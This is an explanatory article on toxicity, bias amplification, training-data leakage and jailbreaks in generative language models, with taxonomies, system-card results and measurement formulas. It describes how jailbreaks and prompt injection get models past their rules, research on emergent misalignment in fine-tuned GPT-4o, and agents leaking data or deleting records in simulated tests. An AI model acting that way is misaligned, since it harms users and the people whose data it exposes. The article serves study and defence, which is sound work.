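# Toxicity, Bias Amplification, Training-Data Leakage and Jailbreaks as Safety Risks of Generative Language Models

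## How language models are built and used, and where the four risks enter

A generative language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build products around these models, the best known being chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models learn from very large collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Some of the models' best-studied failures are toxicity, bias amplification, training-data leakage and jailbreaks.

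Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the chatbot answers with an insult. Another customer asks for a thank-you note to the nurse who gave her a flu shot, and the draft calls the nurse "she", though the customer never mentioned the nurse's sex. A third asks for the shop's WhatsApp number and gets the mobile number of a man unconnected to the business. A fourth asks for help that the pharmacy's rules forbid. The chatbot refuses at first, but provides the help after the user rewords the request a few times.

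The insult is an example of toxicity, which means rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning text. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines toxicity similarly and warns against judging sentences in isolation. "I agree with you" is harmless unless it replies to a slur, and the survey cites a finding that language models were three times as likely to agree with toxic remarks as with neutral ones. Researchers rarely read every output. Instead, they run an automatic classifier and count any output that scores above some cut-off as toxic.

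Bias amplification means that a model's output links a social group to a trait more strongly than its training data does, so a single sentence that calls a nurse "she" can't show it. If 80% of the training sentences about nurses use "she", a model that writes "she" 80% of the time has reproduced the bias, while one that writes it 96% of the time has amplified it.

Training-data leakage is the output of memorised training text that should stay private or protected, such as personal details. The stranger's phone number may or may not be an example, depending on where the digits came from. The reworded request is a jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. A jailbreak is a kind of attack, whereas toxicity, bias amplification and leakage are faults in the output, so one incident can be both: a user might jailbreak the chatbot precisely in order to get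 insults. (Published taxonomies draw these lines in several different ways.)

### From web text to a product

Developers start by collecting text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes modern collections as running to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and drawing on sources such as Common Crawl, a public snapshot of billions of web pages. Commercial developers seldom publish the details, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released its data and code along with the six models covered in its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest model learned from 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning machine-generated.

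Developers then clean the data by removing duplicates, partly because a model memorises repeated text more easily, and by filtering for hate speech. The hate speech filters give mixed results, according to van Duijn and colleagues, and can wrongly remove harmless text in dialects such as African American English. Deng and colleagues note that privacy filters cannot remove all sensitive content. Some insults, stereotypes and phone numbers therefore remain in the training data.

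Pretraining is the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of this collection. The training software adjusts the model's parameters Θ (billions of numbers, also known as its weights) to make the following sum as large as possible:

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that came next in the text, and P is the probability that the model assigned to it given the previous k tokens. The sum grows when the model assigns more probability to what people wrote. It has no term for courtesy, fairness or privacy. If a web page gives a man's name and then his phone number, a model that has stored the digits scores better on that page than one that has to guess. The training objective therefore contributes to leakage, as does the presence of the number in the data.

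A freshly pretrained model mostly just continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. People then compare several of its responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the language model. Companies repeat the cycle as their policies and test prompts change.

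Safety training, part of this later work, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid producing harmful text. It changes what the model tends to do but is not designed to delete what pretraining stored. If anything, the penalty for drifting helps preserve that material. Jailbreaks exploit the gap between what the model tends to do and what it has stored, and the K2 Team's own tests show some of this gap. On a scale where 1 is best, their largest model scored 0.976 on refusing plainly harmful requests and 0.918 on resisting jailbreaks. Its predecessor resisted jailbreaks better, at 0.967, but scored only 0.637 on answering harmless prompts, against 0.800 for the new model. A developer can thus gain some resistance to jailbreaks by making refusals stricter, but the model then turns away more ordinary users. The team adds that its scores are probably too high, since the attacks came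 from a fixed list and no attacker adapted to the answers.

To turn the model into a product, the pharmacy writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. It tells the model to be polite, discuss only the pharmacy's products and never give dosage advice. Software around the model, called a harness, combines the system prompt with the conversation and any documents or web pages that the chatbot has looked up. The combined text is the context, which the model reads before it answers. Contexts have become very long. The K2 Team pretrained on stretches of about 8,000 tokens and then extended most of its models to 512,000, enough for several books.

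The context matters for safety because the model receives the operator's rules and the user's words as one sequence of tokens, and every token can shift the prediction of the next. A jailbreak works through the user's part of the context. In prompt injection, an attacker's text, which may be hidden in a web page the model reads, makes the model follow the attacker instead of the operator or user. The context can also lead to toxic replies, as when a customer's abusive message gets an abusive response.

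### Next-token probabilities, sampling and temperature

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for the larger K2 models has 250,624 entries. The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same context always gives the same answer. Most chatbots instead sample a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

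Temperature is a setting T that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, a model about to write a pronoun for the nurse gives "she" a probability of 0.80, "he" 0.15 and "they" 0.05. At T = 1, these stay the same. At T = 0.5, the software squares them to get 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and rescaling raises "she" to 96%. At T = 2, it takes their square roots, and "she" falls to 59% after rescaling. Greedy decoding, the limit as T goes to zero, writes "she" every time. So a model that learned the proportions of its data exactly can still amplify a stereotype if an engineer lowers the temperature to get more consistent answers.

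The probability of a longer output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) call this the generation probability in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* and use it to study memorisation, the storing of specific training text in a model's weights. If a phone number takes five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 1/4, the whole number has a probability of (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, or about 0.001, so a customer who asks one question will almost certainly not see it.

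### Rare outputs over many tries

A public chatbot gets far more than one question, though. Let p be the probability that a single try produces a given output. The try misses with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, and the only alternative to N misses is at least one hit. So

P(at least one in N tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance that every try misses is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, so the chance that the number comes out at least once is about 63%. The average number of hits is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, but a hit isn't certain, because some batches of a thousand tries contain two or three hits and others contain none.

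Researchers also use the formula in reverse. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves it for the number of tries needed to reach a chosen confidence, which is log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − p). For 95% confidence and p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 tries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) tested the formula on Pythia 6.9B, an openly released model. The model generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the passages turned up about as often as the formula predicts.

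Two assumptions deserve some care. The first is that there is fresh randomness in each try. Under greedy decoding, a thousand repetitions of one prompt yield a thousand copies of one answer. The other is that p stays the same, which is false for real users, who all ask different things. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore give each query its own probability pᵢ and multiply the separate chances of a miss:

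P(at least one in N queries) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

Using the average probability in the simpler formula can understate this risk but never overstate it. If 999 of 1,000 queries never cause a failure and one always does, the average probability is 0.001. The formula then gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, although a failure is certain.

Safety tests can miss rare failures that would appear in deployment. Jones and colleagues note that these tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They found that even prompts a model mostly refuses can have a small chance of succeeding on each try. In the K2 Team's chat tests, each task has at most 200 prompts, and each prompt is tried once. If each of 200 prompts had a 0.001 chance of causing a failure, the test would show no failures about 82% of the time.

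### Where a leaked phone number comes from

*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a real case close to the pharmacy example. In August 2026, a Spanish engineer named Fernando got an angry WhatsApp message from a customer of an online pharmacy. She sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others wrote about a used mountain bike or called about an order of mangoes. At least eight people had contacted him by October, and one of them had got the number from ChatGPT. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a similar case, in which a user asked Meta's assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number.

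In both cases, there are at least three possible explanations for the number, and only the first is training-data leakage. The model may have memorised it from its training data. The chatbot may have just found it on a web page and attached it to the wrong business. Or the model may have made up digits that happen to belong to somebody. Fernando came to doubt this last explanation as the messages kept coming, and with reason, since random digits would be unlikely to match the same man's number eight times. But invented digits need not be random, as a model might favour a number because it looks typical.

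Live search explains some cases. When Novak, a reporter for Gizmodo, asked several chatbots for his own phone number, one ran a search and returned a real number for another man of the same name, while Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, describes an earlier test in which Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who were not public figures. People whose addresses are revealed this way lose privacy, but removing an address from the training data would not help if the chatbot fetched it from a web page.

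Context leakage is the disclosure of private text from the model's current context or from accounts connected to it. For example, a user might get the model to reveal a supplier's discount code that the pharmacy put in its system prompt. The pharmacy can prevent this by removing the code from the prompt. Memorised text is harder to deal with because it is stored in the weights. *K2-Horizon* includes attempts to extract the system prompt among its chat attacks.

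An output alone is not enough to tell whether a model is reproducing text from its training data or copying it from its context. Cooper and colleagues showed this by giving a model passages and telling it to repeat them. It reproduced at equal rates 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, because it was copying from the context. What a customer types into the context may also become training data for a later model, since many AI companies say they train on users' conversations, as ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports.

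Machine-learning researchers also use "data leakage" to mean the presence of test questions in the training data. A model that has already seen the questions scores higher than its abilities warrant, so the K2 Team's data pipeline includes a step to remove benchmark material. This kind of leakage does not expose private information, but it can make safety tests and other tests alike unreliable. For example, a model trained on a published list of jailbreaks may refuse everything on the list and still comply with a new one.

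## How risk taxonomies classify the four

If the pharmacy's managers reported one of their chatbot's failures, a regulator, a security team and the company that built the model would probably each use a different list of risks and put the failure under a different heading. These lists, or taxonomies, differ mainly because they were written for different purposes.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, describes 21 risks in six areas, and a shorter 2022 version keeps the same areas. The 2023 survey by Deng and colleagues organises research on making models safer. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database first released in 2024, sorts risks from dozens of earlier lists into seven domains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a 2024 profile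 of generative AI (AI 600-1), which lists 12 risks for organisations to manage, and a 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (AI 100-2e2025).

Security professionals and benchmark builders also have lists of risks. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit software security foundation, ranks the ten most serious security risks of applications that use language models. It published the current edition in August. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmarks, which test models on 12 categories of hazard.

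| Scheme | Toxicity | Bias | Training-data leakage | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Same area, as stereotypes | Information hazards | No area |
| Deng and colleagues | Toxicity and abusive content | Unfairness and discrimination | Privacy and data leakage | No category; mainly a way of testing |
| MIT repository | Discrimination and toxicity | Same domain | Privacy and security | Same domain as leakage |
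| NIST profile | Split between hateful and abusive content | Harmful bias or homogenisation | Data privacy, or intellectual property | Mentioned under hateful and dangerous content |
| NIST attack taxonomy | None | None | Privacy attacks | Direct prompting attacks |
| OWASP | None | None | Sensitive information disclosure | Part of prompt injection |
| MLCommons | Mostly the hate category | None | Privacy, or intellectual property | A separate benchmark |

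Weidinger and colleagues put toxic language and stereotypes in the same risk area because they trace both to models accurately reflecting natural speech, including its toxic and unjust tendencies. This explains why a model would copy the stereotypes in its data but not why it would exaggerate them, so bias amplification in the strict sense fits the area poorly. NIST's profile names amplification, but in an entry that also covers unequal performance across groups and outputs that are too similar.

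Weidinger and colleagues trace leaks to private data in the training set, so they suggest that developers redact or curate that data, train with differential privacy, or restrict who may use the model. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model. But the same risk area also includes correct guesses about private information. If a model infers a customer's illness from the products she asks about, deleting her records from the training data would not help.

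OWASP's list covers leakage in two entries. Sensitive information disclosure includes personal or confidential data that users typed in and that later reached someone else. Hidden context exposure covers system prompts, descriptions of the model's tools, and retrieved documents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the second entry was called "system prompt leakage" until this edition. A password in the pharmacy's system prompt would belong under both.

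The schemes agree least about jailbreaks. Weidinger and colleagues did their work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, before chatbots that refuse harmful requests were in wide use, and nobody can break a model's rules until it has some. Their nearest area is malicious use, which is a poor substitute. A fraudster needs no jailbreak if the model willingly writes the scam email, and a customer who gets around the pharmacy's rules may just be curious. Deng and colleagues have no separate risk category for attacks on a model. They treat attacks mainly as a way to expose other failures, but their entry on privacy mentions attackers who recover private data, and they count robustness against malicious attacks among the field's core challenges. (They also announce six kinds of risk and then list seven, and remark that researchers have not agreed on what "harmful" means.)

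OWASP treats jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition covers both a customer's reworded request and a hostile instruction on a web page.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their tests

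When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports how they tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a chapter called "Model Safety" on whether the model handles harmful requests safely, and a separate chapter, "Robustness", that covers tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), keeps this division.

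By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, turns early on to "preparedness", the company's term for its work on capabilities that could cause severe harm. It assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the card's results on jailbreak robustness among the safeguards in this part. Under that arrangement, a jailbreak matters mainly because it can bypass the safeguards around a dangerous capability.

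In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic groups bias with user wellbeing and with requests that touch on its usage policy, under "Safeguards and harmlessness". The company's November card puts prompt injection in a different category. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) places it in the chapter on agentic safety, which concerns models that use tools and take actions. Anthropic and Mowshowitz both separate harmful answers from hostile instructions, although they draw the line in different places.

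Privacy is more scattered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card mentions filtering personal information in the chapter on training data, and reports tests of whether agents disclose private data in the chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Astra disclosed data it should not have in 4.3% of tests, compared with 14.1% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A policy that made the agents ask the user before certain actions cut Sol's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%. OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, in a different chapter, also include data theft. The harm is the same, but it happens because an attacker misleads the agent, not because the agent makes a mistake on its own. Both sets of tests measure leakage from the model's context, not leakage of data it memorised in training.

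### The four risks compared

| | Toxicity | Bias amplification | Training-data leakage | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fails | The output is abusive | The output exaggerates a link found in the data | The output reveals memorised text that should stay private or protected | The model breaks a rule it should follow |
| Is an adversary needed? | No, though a user can provoke it | No | No, though an attacker can extract more | Yes, or at least a user pushing against the rules |
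| Who is harmed? | The reader and the people insulted | Members of the group, often without knowing | The person described, or the owner of the text | Anyone from the user to the public, depending on the request |
| Where does the cause lie? | Abusive training text, or abuse in the context | Skewed data, plus training or sampling that exaggerates the skew | Private or protected training text, and an objective that rewards storing it | Knowledge and abilities that safety training covers incompletely |
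| How do researchers measure it? | Share of outputs above a classifier's cut-off | Strength of the link in the output against its strength in the data | Share of known training passages the model reproduces | Attack success rate |

These entries describe typical cases. Toxicity can also involve an adversary, as when a user jailbreaks the pharmacy's chatbot to get insults. Bias amplification is harder to measure than the measurement row suggests, because it requires a comparison with the training data, which commercial developers seldom publish. Outside researchers usually have to measure how stereotyped the output is, without determining whether the model amplified the bias in its training data.

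### Harms, processes and routes

The four risks are different kinds of thing. Toxicity and training-data leakage are bad outputs, such as an insult or a leaked phone number, and they do harm as soon as the wrong person reads them. Bias amplification is a process that can produce bad outputs, but a model can also treat people unfairly by copying an unfair pattern without amplifying it. Memorisation is likewise a process that can cause leakage, yet it isn't usually listed beside toxicity as a separate harm. A jailbreak is a way to get an output, and the harm depends on what that output is, so getting a pharmacy's chatbot to write a limerick breaks a rule but hurts nobody.

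A more consistent list would name the bad outputs (abusive text, stereotyped text, private text) and then record how each came about. But there are good reasons to treat jailbreaks separately, the best of which come from testing.

Toxicity tests usually estimate the share of ordinary prompts that get an abusive reply. Attackers don't care about this average, since they can keep trying until something works. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore gives an attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. A model that fails on 1% of independent attempts has only about a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them, so a failure rate that is fairly good in a toxicity test can be poor in this one. Real attackers may succeed more often than this, because they learn from each answer. OpenAI's simulated attackers also adjust their approach over several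 turns of conversation.

The defences differ as well. A developer can reduce toxicity by cleaning the training data. To counter jailbreaks, OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers and adds classifiers around them in its products. It ran its jailbreak tests without those classifiers to measure the model alone. OWASP's advice on prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. This is sensible for an agent with access to a bank account but does little about an insult, because a chatbot's reply is supposed to reach the customer. The work also tends to fall to different people, with content specialists writing rules about hate speech and security engineers running attack exercises.

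Separate scores can also move in different directions. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, a sibling model. A combined score could have hidden the decline in ordinary refusals.

The first argument against giving jailbreaks a separate category is that it leads to double counting. Suppose the pharmacy reviews a month of conversations and finds 40 toxic replies and 25 successful jailbreaks, and that 15 of the jailbreaks each caused one of the toxic replies. Adding the two categories gives 65 incidents, but this counts those 15 twice, so the true number is 40 + 25 − 15 = 50. A company that adds up its risk categories to decide where to spend money would overestimate its problems, especially where attackers are most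 active.

The number of jailbreaks is also hard to interpret because it depends on the rules. If the pharmacy drops its ban on dosage advice, jailbreaks that obtained such advice no longer count, even though the advice is as good or bad as before. A model with no rules has no jailbreaks, but it may be the most dangerous model of all. Anthropic's phrase "critical severity" takes harm into account, since grading a jailbreak's severity requires looking at what it lets people do.

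MLCommons offers a partial solution in version 0.5 of its Jailbreak benchmark, which covers 12 hazard categories and tested 39 models on text prompts. The benchmark measures a resilience gap, which is the difference between a model's share of acceptable responses without an attack and its share under attack. A model that drops from 80% to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. The benchmark keeps the harm categories fixed and treats the attack as a second dimension, so the gap reflects only the attack's effect.

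The gap can mislead on its own, though. Suppose one model's score drops from 95% to 75% under attack and another's drops from 55% to 50%. The second model's gap is only 5 points, compared with 20 for the first, but it gives unacceptable responses twice as often under attack. A buyer needs the score under attack as well as the gap.

The case for separate tests and teams seems stronger than the case against. Double counting is a bookkeeping problem that an organisation can avoid by recording one harm and one route for each incident. Losing sight of attackers would be worse, because a low average failure rate is weak evidence of what a persistent user can obtain.

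### Safety, security and privacy

The institutions that study these failures disagree in the same way. Safety researchers mostly ask how often a system harms people in ordinary use. Security researchers assume an opponent and ask what that opponent can make the system do. Privacy specialists ask who learns something about a person and whether they had any right to it.

Toxicity and bias amplification usually count as safety problems, jailbreaks as security problems, and leakage as a privacy problem. NIST's attack taxonomy covers training-data extraction and jailbreaks, but not a chatbot that insults a customer unprompted, because no one attacked it. NIST's profile does cover the insult. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* warns that systems that perform well when used as intended can fail under attack, so a good safety score does not guarantee security.

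Real incidents often fit more than one category. Gemini gave out the Spanish engineer's number as an online pharmacy's. A security team might have closed the case because there was no attacker, but the engineer still lost privacy. The answer was also misinformation, because the customer was looking for the pharmacy and reached a stranger.

The same leaked output can also fall into different categories depending on how it was obtained. If a customer accidentally receives a memorised number, this is a privacy failure in ordinary use. If an attacker sends thousands of prompts to collect such numbers, it is a security breach too. The MIT repository handles this better than most schemes because it sorts risks a second time by cause, according to whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It can therefore list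 both events under privacy and still distinguish them by intent.

### Whether these are still the main risks

All four risks fit into two of the MIT repository's seven domains. The other five cover misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, social and environmental harm, and the failures and limitations of AI systems. The four are thus a small but well-studied part of the field, and several newer lists place other risks near the top.

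OWASP's 2026 ranking has the most data behind it. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the leading entries as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (a model having more freedom to act than it should). Misinformation is seventh. According to Invicti, OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a practitioner vote and one-quarter on incident data. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify.

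The practitioner vote and the incident data produced sharply different rankings. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. The two rankings were consistent for sensitive information disclosure.

OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare. Figures on blocked attempts would help to distinguish the two explanations. The databases exist to record vulnerabilities, so they probably never include an insulting reply or a stereotyped thank-you note. The absence of toxicity and bias from OWASP's list is therefore little evidence of how common they are.

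The laboratories seem to prioritise risks by severity rather than frequency. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) analyses misalignment in high-stakes settings at length and updates the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. About five years ago, Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities then several years away.

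These capabilities make jailbreaks more important, to a greater degree than the other three risks. Jailbreaking a weak model might produce an insult or bad advice, while jailbreaking one that can break into well-protected systems could give the user that ability. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's November launch announcement, describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone because it has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Someone who defeated Fable's safeguards would get some of the capabilities Anthropic reserves for those organisations.

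Toxicity, by contrast, has moved down the list. Deng and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers were reducing overt problems such as toxicity and that researchers were turning to harder questions. OpenAI introduced more difficult tests of harmful requests because recent models had scored close to the maximum on the older ones. Lower-ranked failures can still cause harm, and small harms can add up across a very large number of conversations.

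Misinformation is perhaps the strongest candidate to join the four, given its position in OWASP's incident data. Autonomous action is harder to add because the four mostly concern what a model writes. Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot manage orders, and the chatbot deletes a customer's prescription history while trying to correct an address. That incident involves no abuse, stereotype, leak or jailbreak. OpenAI measures such failures in simulated workplaces, where GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of tests without the confirmation policy and Astra did so in none.

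## Toxic text: how it arises, is measured and is reduced

The pharmacy's chatbot insulted a customer, although nobody had trained it to insult anyone. On the web, an angry message often gets an angry reply, so a model trained on web text gives hostile words a higher probability when the context already contains some. Safety training lowers that probability, but seldom to zero.

*GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found no such pattern in human writing. It split about 100,000 web sentences in half and scored both halves with Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. The scores of the two halves had a slightly negative correlation (−0.08), so sentences that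 opened with abuse did not usually end with it. A model that continues the abuse is therefore more influenced by the opening text than the people who wrote its training data were.

Harmless prompts can lead to abuse as well, partly because of the training data. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. Random sampling adds to the risk because a model that happens to produce an insult can become more likely to produce another. The wording of the prompt matters too. For 1,225 of the prompts, all five models in the study produced text scoring at least 0.9. Some of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". Quotation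 marks may be risky because people quote heated remarks more often than dull ones.

### Personas, assigned and learned

An operator can raise the risk of toxic output by giving a chatbot a character to play. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (*Toxicity in ChatGPT*, 2023) collected more than half a million outputs from the March 2023 version of ChatGPT while it played 90 personas. The researchers mostly asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject, and recorded the highest toxicity score among five answers to each prompt. This score averaged 0.11 with no persona and 0.62 for "a bad person". Dictator personas averaged 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15.

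The persona affected refusals as well as vocabulary. ChatGPT answered about 13% of requests for something toxic without a persona, and 96% as "a bad person". These requests invited abuse, so the results are limited evidence about ordinary conversations. But when the researchers had ChatGPT complete unfinished sentences from the web, the persona also raised its toxicity score, from 0.09 to 0.42. That model is no longer in use, but instructions can still make a chatbot abusive. xAI's Grok posted abusive messages in July 2025 after a change to its instructions.

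Training can also bring out an unintended persona. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on small sets of examples, each made up of 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on car-maintenance answers suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so a breakdown of that training can't be the whole explanation.

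To look for the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features (2.1 million in this case), many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then added each feature to the original model's activity to see whether that model's behaviour changed.

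The feature with the strongest effect activates most in ordinary text on speech by morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to normal GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The feature also activates strongly on role-play jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including villains. Because a villain would give bad car advice, fine-tuning on such advice can strengthen the villain character and make its other behaviours more likely too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of the features that represent such characters in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for those most closely connected to the features and found recurring stories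 about villainous characters and domination. Changing a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned.

The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature causes the behaviour, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The name "toxic" is less precise, since Wang and colleagues graded answers for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts, which covers much more than rude language. The wrong answers were also synthetic. When the team fine-tuned on text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

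The feature may be useful as a warning because its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The ordinary behavioural test found no misalignment at that level, and began to detect it at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for computer code. Further training quickly reduced misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, to 0.1% after 35 steps with four examples of correct code each.

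### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Gehman and colleagues introduced the standard test of toxic output in 2020. They used the first halves of their web sentences as prompts, about 22,000 toxic and 77,000 non-toxic. For each prompt, a model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and they scored each continuation with Perspective.

Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. If P is the set of prompts and t(p, i) is the score of the i-th continuation of prompt p, then

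Expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) Σₚ max(t(p, 1), …, t(p, 25))

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8. Their average is about 0.13, but the prompt contributes 0.8 to the expected maximum and counts towards the toxicity probability. Both metrics measure a model's worst behaviour over repeated tries.

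This makes the numbers easy to misread. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. It would be correct to report either that the model "turns toxic after 53% of prompts" or that 97% of its continuations are not toxic.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-1 had a toxicity probability of 60%, GPT-2 48% and GPT-3 50%. On toxic prompts, all three were between 87% and 90%. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and the GPT-2 version tested had about 117 million, so size alone made little difference. Gehman and colleagues attributed the similar scores to similar training text.

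Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the GPT-2 test with a single continuation per prompt and found that 4.2% scored above 0.5. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 tries would give a toxicity probability of about 66%, well above the 48% that Gehman and colleagues measured. The likely reason is that the risk is concentrated. A few dangerous prompts produce several toxic continuations each but count only once, and many safe prompts produce none. (Perspective also changed between the two studies, but it became more lenient, which would make the gap larger.)

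### Newer models and mismatched metrics

In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested seven open-weight models that are newer than GPT-3 but well behind today's best. They compared some base models, which had only been pretrained, with "instruct" versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
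|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |

The later training clearly helps, and far more when the prompt is harmless. However, Zhang and colleagues' descriptions of their metrics don't fit their figures. They describe toxicity probability as a model's average score written as a percentage, and expected maximum toxicity as the highest score it could reach. For the base Llama model on toxic prompts, they report 98.75% and 0.84 respectively, but an average can't exceed the maximum. The figures look more like the 2020 metrics. Comparisons within the table should still hold, because every model went through the same procedure.

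Later training can also undo the improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained further to reason step by step before answering. On about 1,200 toxic prompts, the original instruct models had an "expected toxicity" of 17.7%. This rose to 41.9% in models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, 31.4% in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and 20.3% in models trained by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a stronger one. A system prompt forbidding toxic text lowered the original models to 13.5% but the fine-tuned ones only to 40.9%.

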